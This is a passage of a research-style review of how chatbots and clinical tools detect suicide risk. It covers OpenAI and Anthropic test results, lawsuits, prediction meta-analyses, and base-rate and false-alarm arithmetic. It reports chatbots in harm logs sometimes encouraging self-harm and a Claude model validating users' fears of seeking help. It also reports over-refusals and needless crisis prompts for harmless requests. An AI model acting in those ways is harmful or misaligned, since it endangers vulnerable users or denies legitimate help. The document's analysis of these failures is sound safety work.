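Most of OpenAI's other published figures measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the same two versions on a different test, where the score for conversations with self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health topics OpenAI tested, clinicians agreed with one another about which replies were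 desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI picks difficult conversations for these tests, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. The scores also don't separate detecting suicide risk from responding to it, as in the test by Li and colleagues.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short exchanges but can become less reliable in longer ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). This fits the decline that Kalinich and colleagues later measured in many models. By October, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. It also published a comparison of models in long conversations where users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Refusing these requests is important, but they are explicit, so there is little to detect.

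In 2026, OpenAI introduced short notes on earlier warning signs, which address indirect signs more directly. OpenAI reports that the update improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones, but it does not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

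The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Some therefore contain mistakes, which could make a harmless question look suspicious. OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing everyday chats with and without the notes, and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. This is reassuring for most users, but false alarms are more likely in conversations with nurses, novelists and people in mourning, so a better check would use those.

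OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to concealment. It uses difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can become clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. OpenAI ran the test with and without safety information from other conversations, and reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set. It also found that the model refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so the gains probably don't come from greater caution with everyone. But a careful reader can work out the intent in these conversations, and better reading does not help when a user never gives enough evidence of it.

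### Anthropic's classifier and tests

Anthropic says it regularly evaluates the systems that trigger its crisis banner, but its protocol for suicide and self-harm gives no accuracy figures for them. A single positive predictive value would be hard to interpret because the systems are also meant to respond to some people who have no suicidal thoughts themselves, such as someone asking how to help a friend in distress.

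Anthropic publishes more about Claude's replies. In one test, its researchers took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations badly, and the researchers had newer models continue them from the middle. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%. Unlike most tests, this one used real users' words, but the researchers could select only conversations in which the struggle was visible.

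More recent results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. On single requests that might indicate risk, the model gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts) and 100% of the time with the prompt used on Claude.ai. Multi-turn conversations, in which another Claude model played the user, were much harder. The table shows the share of these conversations that each model handled appropriately throughout.

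| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 69% (± 9) | 63% (± 10) | 60% (± 14) | 58% (± 14) | 54% (± 14) |
| With the Claude.ai prompt | 90% (± 9) | 90% (± 6) | 94% (± 7) | 100% | Not offered there |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, but the effect of the system prompt is clear. As in the tests by Cantor and colleagues, a product that another company builds on the same model may behave quite differently from the model maker's own chatbot. Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it addressed them largely by changing the system prompt.

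The card also reports how often the models refused harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 refused none without the system prompt and 0.45% with it. This is the closest figure Anthropic gives to a false alarm rate, but it leaves out other kinds of overreaction. For example, if Claude answered a student's question about suicide statistics and then urged the student to call a crisis line, that would not count as a refusal. The tests also exclude the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, so they don't measure how often the banner appears unnecessarily.

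Anthropic's experts noticed that the new Claude model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 had, but sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Those fears are among the main reasons people hide suicidal thoughts, so such replies could make some users more guarded the next time somebody asks.

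Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, independently tested Claude using accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and stayed on the issue even if they tried to change the subject. This is encouraging for users who reveal something and then retreat, but it doesn't show whether Claude can detect risk in users who give no initial signal.

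### Court cases and harmful conversations

Lawsuits over deaths have drawn attention to the signs of suicide risk that chatbots miss, but some complaints allege inadequate responses more than missed signs. Complaints give one side's account, and a family's lawyers choose which messages to include.

In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in 2025 allege that he wrote openly to ChatGPT about suicide, that he sometimes gave a false reason for his questions, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If these allegations are true, he gave the false reasons after plain statements that should have made them easy to doubt, and the systems detected the danger, but this did not lead to effective help. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI, replying to a wrongful death suit over an American teenager,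 denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. A chatbot that encourages a user to seek help has usually noticed that something is wrong, so this defence also suggests that the dispute is about how the chatbot responded.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which mentions these suits, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them. Among the 391,562 messages, the researchers validated 69 in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots frequently acknowledged the user's feelings, which suggests they had recognised what the user was saying, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm.

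Moore and colleagues chose people who had already come to harm, so their results cannot show how often chatbots respond this badly. The 69 messages probably also undercount suicidal thoughts in the logs. The language model used to find them read each message with only the three before it, so it could easily miss hints spread over a long conversation. The researchers also set a strict cut-off to avoid false matches.

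Lawsuits and logs from people who report harm are unlikely to reveal many cases of complete concealment. The family of the woman whose death NPR reported could learn about her suicidal thoughts because she had told ChatGPT. If she had hidden them from the chatbot too, the log would have contained little to report or sue over. Public cases therefore overrepresent people who told a chatbot openly about their suicidal thoughts, and an absence of lawsuits over hidden intent is not evidence that chatbots detect it.

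## How well suicide can be predicted at all

Even if a chatbot's safety system could identify exactly what each user was thinking, it couldn't predict with certainty who would attempt suicide, because it couldn't foresee whether suicidal thoughts would pass by morning or whether the user would get bad news the next day. Researchers have spent more than 50 years measuring how well suicide attempts and deaths can be predicted. Nearly all of their evidence comes from patients, questionnaires and health records, but it gives a rough idea of how well anyone could predict them from a chatbot conversation.

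### Risk factors and stated suicidal thoughts

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, combined 365 studies that followed people over time. For every outcome, prediction was only slightly better than chance. No broad category of risk factor predicted much better than the others, and predictions had not improved over the 50 years the studies covered.

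In a summary of the work, Franklin and Ribeiro write that hundreds of characteristics do predict suicidal thoughts and behaviours, but only slightly better than random guessing. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time and followed people for years, nearly ten on average. How hopeless someone feels one year may have little bearing on what they do eight years later. The meta-analysis therefore recommended a shift from single factors to algorithms that combine many of them.

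Stated suicidal thoughts seem a more direct warning, and they are also what a chatbot is best placed to notice. Researchers pooled 71 studies, covering about 4.7 million people, to test how well these statements predict suicide. Of those who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier, compared with 14% of those who did not. The AUC was 0.68. In the 29 studies that followed a group over time, for nine years on average, 1.7% of the people who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide.

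Among people outside psychiatric care, who probably have more in common with a chatbot's users, only 22% of those who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts. Of those who had expressed such thoughts, 0.3% died by suicide (the positive predictive value).

Some of the other 59% or 78% presumably hid suicidal thoughts, as many of the patients in Busch and colleagues' hospital charts seem to have done. Others may have had no such thoughts until months or years after the assessment, so these percentages don't measure how many people denied them. Sensitivity also ranged from 0% to 97% across studies, partly because some groups contained many more people with suicidal thoughts than others. Plans were associated with about 8.5 times the odds of suicide, compared with 3 times for a wish to die, although only six studies reported on either. This difference gives some support to treating "plan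 or intent" as a separate target for detection.

Prediction is somewhat better over a shorter follow-up. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson et al., 2018) describes the team's earlier work on a depression questionnaire that asks how often a patient has thoughts of death or self-harm. Over the next 90 days, patients who answered "nearly every day" were seven times as likely to attempt suicide as those who answered "not at all", and six times as likely to die by suicide. But a third of the attempts and deaths followed an answer of "not at all". Better detection of concealment could correct only the answers that were false when given, and nobody knows how many were.

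### Scales and clinicians

Scales combine several questions and are meant to predict better than a single one. *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of the five-step Columbia scale. People with past suicidal behaviour had 3.14 times the odds of a later non-fatal attempt. Each step up in the severity of ideation multiplied the odds by 1.46, so someone on the top step would have about 4.5 times the odds of someone on the bottom one.

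Such odds ratios are less useful for prediction than they sound. Suppose that 20% of the people who will not attempt suicide have a history of suicidal behaviour. With an odds ratio of 3.14, about 44% of the people who will attempt it would have such a history. A system that flagged everyone with a history would miss more than half of the people who will attempt suicide and wrongly flag 20% of those who will not.

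Daray and colleagues did not pool sensitivity or specificity because the studies followed people for such different periods. They conclude that the scale can identify people at higher risk but advise clinicians not to rely on it alone. Four of the ten authors receive royalties from its commercial use, and the results for past behaviour show signs of publication bias. Only two studies measured deaths. Both found that higher scores went with a higher risk, but Simpson and colleagues, who ran the larger one, titled their paper "Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge". Both findings can be true, because people with high scores can be at higher risk even if most of those who die had low scores.

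*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of psychological scales and biological tests. Of the people these instruments classed as high risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves again, over periods ranging from a few months to more than ten years. In the higher-quality studies, the self-harm figure was 16.1%. Carter and colleagues point out that about 16% of all patients treated in hospital for self-harm repeat it. On that comparison, a clinician learns almost nothing new from a "high risk" label, although the patients in the two sets of studies were not the same.

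Clinicians can use information that a scale leaves out, such as how a patient looks and behaves. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues) combined eight evaluations in which clinicians made 22,499 predictions without a scale, mostly about patients in hospital after self-harm. The outcome was usually another episode of self-harm within a year. Sensitivity was 31%, meaning that clinicians had not rated more than two-thirds of the patients who repeated self-harm as high risk. Specificity was 85%. The ratings did contain some information, since 22% of patients rated high risk harmed themselves again, compared with 11% of the rest.

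According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, most scales used after self-harm did no better than ratings by clinicians or by the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse.

For the Swedish study *Clinical Prediction of Suicide and Undetermined Death*, Brådvik, Berglund and colleagues (2017) interviewed addiction clinic staff within days of a patient's death, before anyone there knew the cause, and asked whether they thought it was suicide. The staff remembered 157 patients, 20 of whom had died by suicide, and identified 9 of those 20 (45%). The paper calls this less than chance, which is wrong. Guessing would have produced similar rates in both groups, but the staff suspected suicide, or mentioned threats they had not taken seriously, for 17% of the patients who had died in other ways. Still, they missed 11 of the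 20 suicides, even though knowing that the patient had died made their task easier than forecasting. Brådvik and colleagues suggest that the staff could judge a patient's resilience but did not know what had happened in the patient's life since their last contact. A chatbot also doesn't know what happens to a user after a conversation ends.

### Statistical models on health records

Statistical models combine hundreds of facts from a patient's records and give each a weight learned from earlier cases. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, covered 64 such models and more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80. But for most of the models that predicted death, at most 1 in 100 of the people flagged died by suicide.

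Simon and colleagues built one of the better models from records of nearly 20 million outpatient visits by about 3 million people in seven American health systems. Its 313 possible predictors included past attempts, diagnoses, medication, emergency care and answers to the depression questionnaire. They fitted the model on 65% of the visits and tested it on the rest. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores preceded 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicide deaths in the next 90 days. In that group, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by it. The AUC was 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths.

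A model can rank visits well and still be wrong about nearly all of those it scores highest, because suicide is so rare. The results imply that a suicide followed about 27 of every 100,000 visits, and that 13 of those 27 visits were among the 5,000 with the highest scores, which gives the PPV of 0.26%. The AUC of 0.86 means that a visit followed by suicide scores higher, on average, than 86% of the other visits. The remaining 14% amount to about 14,000 visits that scored higher although no suicide followed.

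The most comprehensive recent review is less favourable to such models. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. When a study reported results at several thresholds, the review used the one that flags the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk. The table gives its figures for six models, including Simon and colleagues' model for suicide deaths, one by Kessler and colleagues for veterans leaving psychiatric hospital, and two by Walsh and colleagues and by Wilimitis and colleagues. "Base rate" is the share of the sample with the outcome.

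| Model | Outcome and period | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 2018 | Suicide, 90 days | 0.03% | 48% | 96% | 0.3% |
| Kessler, 2020 | Suicide, 1 year | 0.3% | 22% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Walsh, 2017 | Self-harm, 1 year | 63% | 98% | 58% | 80% |
| Wilimitis, 2022 | Self-harm, 180 days | 0.4% | 59% | 95% | 4.8% |
| TransformEHR, 2025 | Suicide, 180 days | 0.1% | 45% | 96% | 1.6% |
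| Guardian-BERT, 2025 | Self-harm, over 1 year | 18% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

The two models with high PPVs are also the two with high base rates, and in both cases the study design set the base rate. Walsh and colleagues compared patients who had attempted suicide with patients who had other injuries. The first group made up 63% of the sample, a higher share than in the population of any clinic or chatbot. A flag therefore raised the probability only from 63% to 80%.

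In a later, harder test, *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) ran a model live on 77,973 patients to predict suicide attempts within 30 days. The model performed well in nonpsychiatric settings but not equally well everywhere, and the researchers concluded that a model needs updating and recalibrating before it is used in a new setting. Applying a hospital model to chatbot users would be a much larger change of setting.

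The pooled results also vary with study design. In studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with selected controls, the models had a sensitivity of 82% and an AUC of 0.93 for self-harm. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, sensitivity was 46% and the AUC was 0.80. For suicide deaths in whole groups, sensitivity was 45%, specificity was 95% and the AUC was 0.69. Spittal and colleagues estimate a PPV of 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, and conclude that the models are no better than the older scales.

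PPV depends on how common the outcome is and how long researchers wait for it, as well as on the method, so similar PPVs don't prove that two methods are equally good. A fairer comparison is how much a flag changes the odds. In the pooled studies, a model's flag multiplies the odds of suicide by about 10, while stated suicidal thoughts multiply them by about 3 (41% divided by 14%). Part of the difference comes from the models' stricter threshold, which flags fewer people. The AUCs, which don't depend on one threshold, are almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.68.

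Other reviews report better figures. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, report a median of 0.81, on a measure equivalent to the AUC, for models tested on new data. The gap is probably partly because Seyedsalehi and colleagues used the values each study reported, while Spittal and colleagues appear to have reconstructed a curve from one threshold per study. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, an overview, cites a meta-analysis that found machine learning predicts suicide-related outcomes significantly better than older methods.

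Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified five models that predicted well on new data, including Simon and colleagues' model. But researchers had tested only 14 of the review's 167 models on new data, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias. For 41 models, developers had made attempts or deaths more common in the training data by changing the mix of cases, and they later corrected only one model for this change. Without that correction, a model may rank people correctly by risk but produce probabilities that are many times too high, which could mislead a company that uses them to set thresholds.

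### Language models on clinical notes

Most of these models use coded data such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Clinical notes contain more detail about what a patient said, so a model that reads them well might predict better. Two models in the table use related approaches. Guardian-BERT is a language model that read free-text notes from a Spanish hospital. TransformEHR applies the transformer, the design behind current language models, to the health records of American veterans in psychiatric hospitals.

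Guardian-BERT's results are far above the average, but its developers compared about 140 patients treated for self-harm with other psychiatric patients, the design that inflated results in other studies. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group where 2.1% of people harmed themselves (Spittal and colleagues' average for whole-group studies), its PPV would fall from 87% to about 39%. That would still be excellent for this field, but we can't assume sensitivity and specificity would stay the same without a test. TransformEHR was tested more realistically, on 126,800 patients, and its sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 96% almost match the pooled figures for older models.

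These two results do not show that language models beat older methods at predicting suicidal behaviour. Spittal and colleagues' search ended in April 2025, so it could not include the much more capable models released since. A more capable model should extract more from a clinical note, and probably more still from a long conversation. But a note contains only what the patient revealed and the clinician thought worth writing down, and it cannot cover what happens after the day of the appointment.

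### States that change within hours

Suicide is hard to predict partly because of events that follow an assessment, and partly because suicidal states are unstable. Someone being assessed cannot report an intention they have not yet formed. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, a summary for family doctors of guidance from NHS England, mentions evidence that people may have no planned intent minutes before they act on a suicidal thought. Brådvik and colleagues cite a study in which half of suicide attempts happened within an hour of drinking alcohol.

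A single assessment can easily miss brief suicidal urges. Suppose a person has strong urges for two hours on each of three days a month. Those six hours make up less than 1% of the month, so a clinician who asks at a random moment will almost certainly find no urges, and the person can truthfully deny having any. The clinician could ask about the past month instead, but then the answer depends on the person's memory and willingness to tell.

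Chatbots might have an advantage in predicting suicide because people can use them at any hour and may turn to them when they feel worst. A chatbot that someone uses every evening has many more chances to detect a change than a doctor who sees them twice a year. No study described here has tested whether this leads to better predictions. More frequent assessments also produce more false alarms, because most periods of distress pass. In Entwistle and colleagues' study, distressed language increased both before and after people disclosed suicidality.

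Short-term forecasts are the most promising direction, because a warning about the next week is easier to act on than one about the next decade. Daray and colleagues mention a Swedish study of 18,684 adults in which the Columbia scale predicted suicide within a week and within a month, and they believe it was the first to do so over such a short period. But shortening the period makes the outcome rarer. Spittal and colleagues cite patients leaving psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of whom harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. If a flag multiplied the odds by 20, twice what current models achieve, 58% of flagged patients would harm themselves within the year and 30% within the four weeks. A short-term model must therefore be considerably more accurate to achieve the same PPV.

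### The dispute over risk categories

Researchers largely agree on these numbers but draw opposite conclusions. Sceptics mainly object to sorting patients into high and low risk. Ryan and Large, quoted by Woodford and colleagues, call such sorting "at best unhelpful" and warn that at worst it will prevent patients from getting care they need. Spittal and colleagues argue that a hospital that reserves intensive treatment for the group rated highest risk would mostly treat people who would not have attempted suicide, and would miss most of those who do. They would rather offer every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs, help with the risk factors that can be changed, and proven aftercare.

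English guidance also advises clinicians not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or goes home. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* attributes this advice to the 2022 self-harm guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets clinical standards in England. In 2025 NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners. NB Medical reports that the new guidance calls fixed categories of risk "unacceptable" and stresses that 80% of people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been judged low risk at their last encounter.

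That last figure, like the one from the British inquiry described earlier, partly reflects how many patients services rate low risk. If services rated 90% of patients low risk, the other 10% would still be dying by suicide at more than twice the rate of the low-risk group. Large and colleagues' own review of risk categories, which Woodford and colleagues cite, found a larger difference. Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The ratings therefore had some predictive value, although the high-risk category included only 56% of the deaths.

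Defenders of suicide prediction can cite results like those of Simon and colleagues, in which the 5% of visits with the highest risk scores preceded almost half of the suicide deaths. They can argue that a health system with limited staff has good reason to look at those visits first, and that a 5.4% chance of a suicide attempt within 90 days is high enough to justify a phone call, even though about 95% of the people called would not have made an attempt. Sceptics can point out that in the same study 57% of attempts followed visits outside the top 5%, and that the 75% of visits with the lowest scores preceded 21% of attempts.

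Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also criticise the evidence behind the English guidance. They say that NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), on which the recommendations are based, included only two studies. Both compared how accurately different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm, so neither tested a statistical model or measured what happens to patients when clinicians use one. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and saw no need to recommend further research. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that clinicians might use a low score to deny someone care, but note that clinicians can also deny care based on their own judgement. Nobody, they add, has compared the two. They still do not want hospitals to adopt the models before proper testing.

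Their criticism of the review process seems fair, but the much larger meta-analyses also find that the tools have low sensitivity and low PPV. Both sides have a stake in the matter. Fazel helped develop several of the models he defends. Spittal, Carter, Kapur and Pirkis co-wrote all three of the sceptical meta-analyses, which cover scales, clinicians and machine learning, and Carter led the Australian and New Zealand guideline that gives similar advice. Spittal, Carter and Pirkis had earlier built a risk score for self-harm themselves, so they did not start out opposed to prediction. Kessler, who has built several models, concluded with colleagues in *Suicide prediction models* (2020) that the existing tools are suboptimal.

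Much of the disagreement is about how a flag will be used. Using a low score to send someone home requires high sensitivity, but in studies that followed whole groups of patients, the statistical models detected fewer than half of the cases on average. Using a high score to offer extra care requires much less accuracy, provided that the offer is harmless and everyone else still gets their usual care. A randomised trial in three American health systems is testing whether a model used in mental health clinics reduces suicide attempts, which measures of accuracy alone cannot establish.

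The English alternative of assessing every patient's needs depends on a clinician already seeing the patient. A chatbot company has no clinician with each user, so it needs a rule for when to involve one. It can still follow part of the English advice by making sources of help easy for all users to find, whatever their risk score.

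## Low base rates and false alarms

To decide when to involve a person, a chatbot company has to know how many of its flags will be wrong. That depends on the detector's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of users or conversations that are true cases. If the base rate is low enough, even a very accurate detector raises far more false alarms than correct flags.

### Bayes' rule for a flag

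Suppose that a detector screens N people. Of these, N × base rate are true cases, and the detector flags N × base rate × sensitivity. The other N × (1 − base rate) people are not cases, and it wrongly flags N × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives PPV. N cancels out, which leaves Bayes' rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

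*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes a calculation that shows how much the base rate matters. A screening scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of 96% in a group where 20% of people die by suicide, but a PPV of 1.3% in the whole US population, where about 13 people in 100,000 do.

The rule is easier to use with odds, the number of true cases for each non-case:

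odds after a flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction is the positive likelihood ratio. Fanshawe and Fazel (*The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, 2021) calculate that at a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a ratio of 11 to reach a PPV of 10%, 33 to reach 25% and 99 to reach 50%. They doubt that prediction tools can achieve such high ratios. The pooled models for suicide deaths in the previous section had a ratio of about 10. The judge in the Ash audit had a ratio of about 119, but it only had to recognise suicidal content in a finished conversation, and the estimate is based on six true cases.

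### Content, attempts and deaths

The table applies Bayes' rule to a million conversations (for suicidal content) or a million people (for attempts and deaths).

| Target | Base rate | Sensitivity / specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal content, as common as on Ash | 1% | 100% / 99.16% | 10,000 | 8,300 | 55% |
| Suicidal content, if much rarer | 0.15% | 100% / 99.16% | 1,500 | 8,400 | 15% |
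| Attempt within a month, ages 12 to 17 | 0.24% | 80% / 99% | 1,900 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Attempt within a month, adults | 0.075% | 80% / 99% | 600 | 10,000 | 6% |
| Death within a week, all ages | 0.00017% | 80% / 99% | 1.4 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The first two rows use the accuracy that *Beyond Simulations* measured for the Ash judge. Both have almost the same number of false alarms, but PPV is lower at the lower base rate because there are fewer true cases. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%, which gives a PPV between 35% and 77% at the higher base rate and between 7% and 33% at the lower one.

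The 0.15% figure is OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users. It counts users rather than conversations and leaves out milder signs, so the share of ChatGPT conversations with suicidal content could be higher or lower. OpenAI's rate for messages is 0.05%, and at that rate an equally accurate detector scoring single messages would have a PPV of only 6%.

The attempt rates come from SAMHSA, whose 2025 survey found that 0.9% of adults and 2.9% of adolescents had attempted suicide in the past year. Dividing by 12 gives rough monthly rates, which are slightly too low because someone who attempted suicide in two different months counts only once in the annual figure. The survey also leaves out people in institutions and depends on honest answers. For ages 18 to 25, The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* gives an annual rate of 2% from the same survey, which implies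 a PPV of about 12%.

A sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 99% is also much better than models have achieved when tested on whole groups of patients. With a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, which are close to the pooled results, a system would correctly flag about 340 of the 750 adults who will attempt suicide within the month and raise 50,000 false alarms, or almost 150 for each correct flag.

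UN News (2025) reports a worldwide suicide rate of 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 2021, with regional rates including 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean and 11.5 in Africa. At the worldwide rate, fewer than two of a million users would die by suicide in a given week. The detector would find one or two of them and flag about 10,000 other people, or some 7,300 for each correct flag. For half of its flags to be correct, it could raise only one false alarm per 730,000 people.

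A company would find it very hard to check whether its detector was that good. It would take more than a year for 100 people among a million users to die by suicide, and the company would have to find out who they were. Even simple questions about rare outcomes require large samples. Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that researchers need more than 14,000 people to show reliably that a risk factor found in a tenth of them doubles a 1% risk.

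Researchers test existing models over longer periods, which makes their results look better than those in the last row of the table. Even so, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021) estimates that 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide are false alarms.

Many people wrongly flagged for a future suicide attempt or death may still have suicidal thoughts, be in distress and want help, since adults who seriously consider suicide in a given year outnumber those who attempt it by about six to one. A low PPV can therefore still justify some kinds of action, as *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues, but it does not justify telling anyone that a particular user is about to die.

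### Whether users resemble the population

The survey and mortality rates all describe general populations, and a chatbot's users may be at higher or lower risk. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (2026) cites preliminary American surveys in which about 24% of adults, and about 49% of those with mental health challenges, had used language models for mental health support. If both figures are right, mental health challenges are about twice as common among these users as among adults in general. If their rate of suicide attempts were also twice as high, the PPV for adults in the table would rise from 6% to 11%.

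But most people also use general chatbots for other things, and many never mention their mental health. The average ChatGPT user may resemble the average adult much more than the average Ash user does.

Published figures on chatbot use are of little help in estimating the base rate. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, contrast one developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a report that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. They suggest that such figures may reflect different definitions rather than competing measurements of the same thing. To know its detector's positive predictive value, a company has to measure the base rate among its own users, using its detector's definition.

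### The price of catching hidden cases

If a company lowers its threshold to catch more people who hide suicidal thoughts, it also flags more people who have none. In an invented example, 10,000 of a million users are having suicidal thoughts, and half of them hide it. At a strict threshold, the detector catches 95% of the open cases and 10% of the hidden ones, and wrongly flags 1% of users without suicidal thoughts. A lower threshold catches 40% of the hidden cases but wrongly flags 5% of users without suicidal thoughts.

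The lower threshold identifies 1,500 more people but produces 39,600 more false alarms, or 26 for each extra person identified. Overall sensitivity rises from 52.5% to 67.5%, while PPV falls from 35% to 12%. If only 0.15% of users were having suicidal thoughts, the same change would identify 225 more people, with about 178 additional false alarms for each.

Even this trade-off may be too favourable. Under the limit described earlier, a detector can catch 40% of concealers at a 5% false alarm rate only if the total variation distance between their writing and other people's is at least 0.35. In the example of the "I" words, the distance was 0.13.

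*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* provides a real example of the same trade-off, although its model used coded health records instead of conversations. Of 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 later showed suicidal behaviour. At a specificity of 99%, the model found one of the 52 and wrongly flagged 75 other patients. At 95%, it found 12 and wrongly flagged 375, which is about 27 more false alarms for each extra case, much as in the invented example. At 90%, it found only seven more cases, with 54 more false alarms for each.

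More frequent flags could also lead more users to hide their thoughts, as the prospect of a phone call did for many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants. In the invented example, if the share of people at risk who are open fell from 50% to about 23%, the lower threshold would detect no more people than the strict one. A smaller drop would still reduce the gain, and the false alarms would remain.

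### Who is likely to be flagged wrongly

False alarms are most likely among people who write about death for other reasons, such as novelists, students, clinicians and people in mourning. People who use dark idioms can also be flagged wrongly. In Bloom and colleagues' study of teenagers, jokes and exaggeration made up a fifth of the phone entries that staff judged to be about suicide.

More has been published about false alarms in school monitoring than in chatbots. Many American schools use Gaggle, a program that scans students' documents and messages for references to self-harm, violence and other dangers. Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. In Vancouver, Washington, according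 to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, monitoring software raised suicide alerts on over 1,000 documents and alerts about violent threats on almost 800. Many alerts were serious, but one false alarm sent a student to the principal's office over a short story. Neither set of figures includes a false alarm rate for suicide alone. Fortune notes that companies do not disclose such rates, so the public learns of them only where schools keep their own count.

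A detector with high overall specificity can still wrongly flag one group of users far more often than others. Suppose that, among users who aren't at risk, 2% often write about death because of their work, studies or a bereavement. If the detector wrongly flags 30% of this group and 0.4% of the rest, its overall specificity is still 99%, but the group receives about 60% of the false alarms. A test on ordinary conversations might include too few of these people to reveal the problem.

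Dialect and language could have a similar effect. A detector trained mainly on one variety of English may misread expressions that are ordinary in another. The Korean study described earlier suggests that even simple signs such as pronouns may not carry over between languages. No study described here reports false alarm rates by dialect or language, so the size of any difference is unknown. EFF, a digital rights group, says that school monitoring software often disproportionately targets disadvantaged, minority and LGBTQ youth. Its evidence comes from a project on flagged websites and does not measure differences in suicide alerts, but it is a reason to test for them.

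The Ash sample could not have settled the matter either, because it had only five false alarms. If speakers of one dialect made up 10% of users and had a false alarm rate of 3%, compared with 1% for everyone else, they would account for a quarter of all false alarms, or about one of the five in this sample.

### Adding a second check

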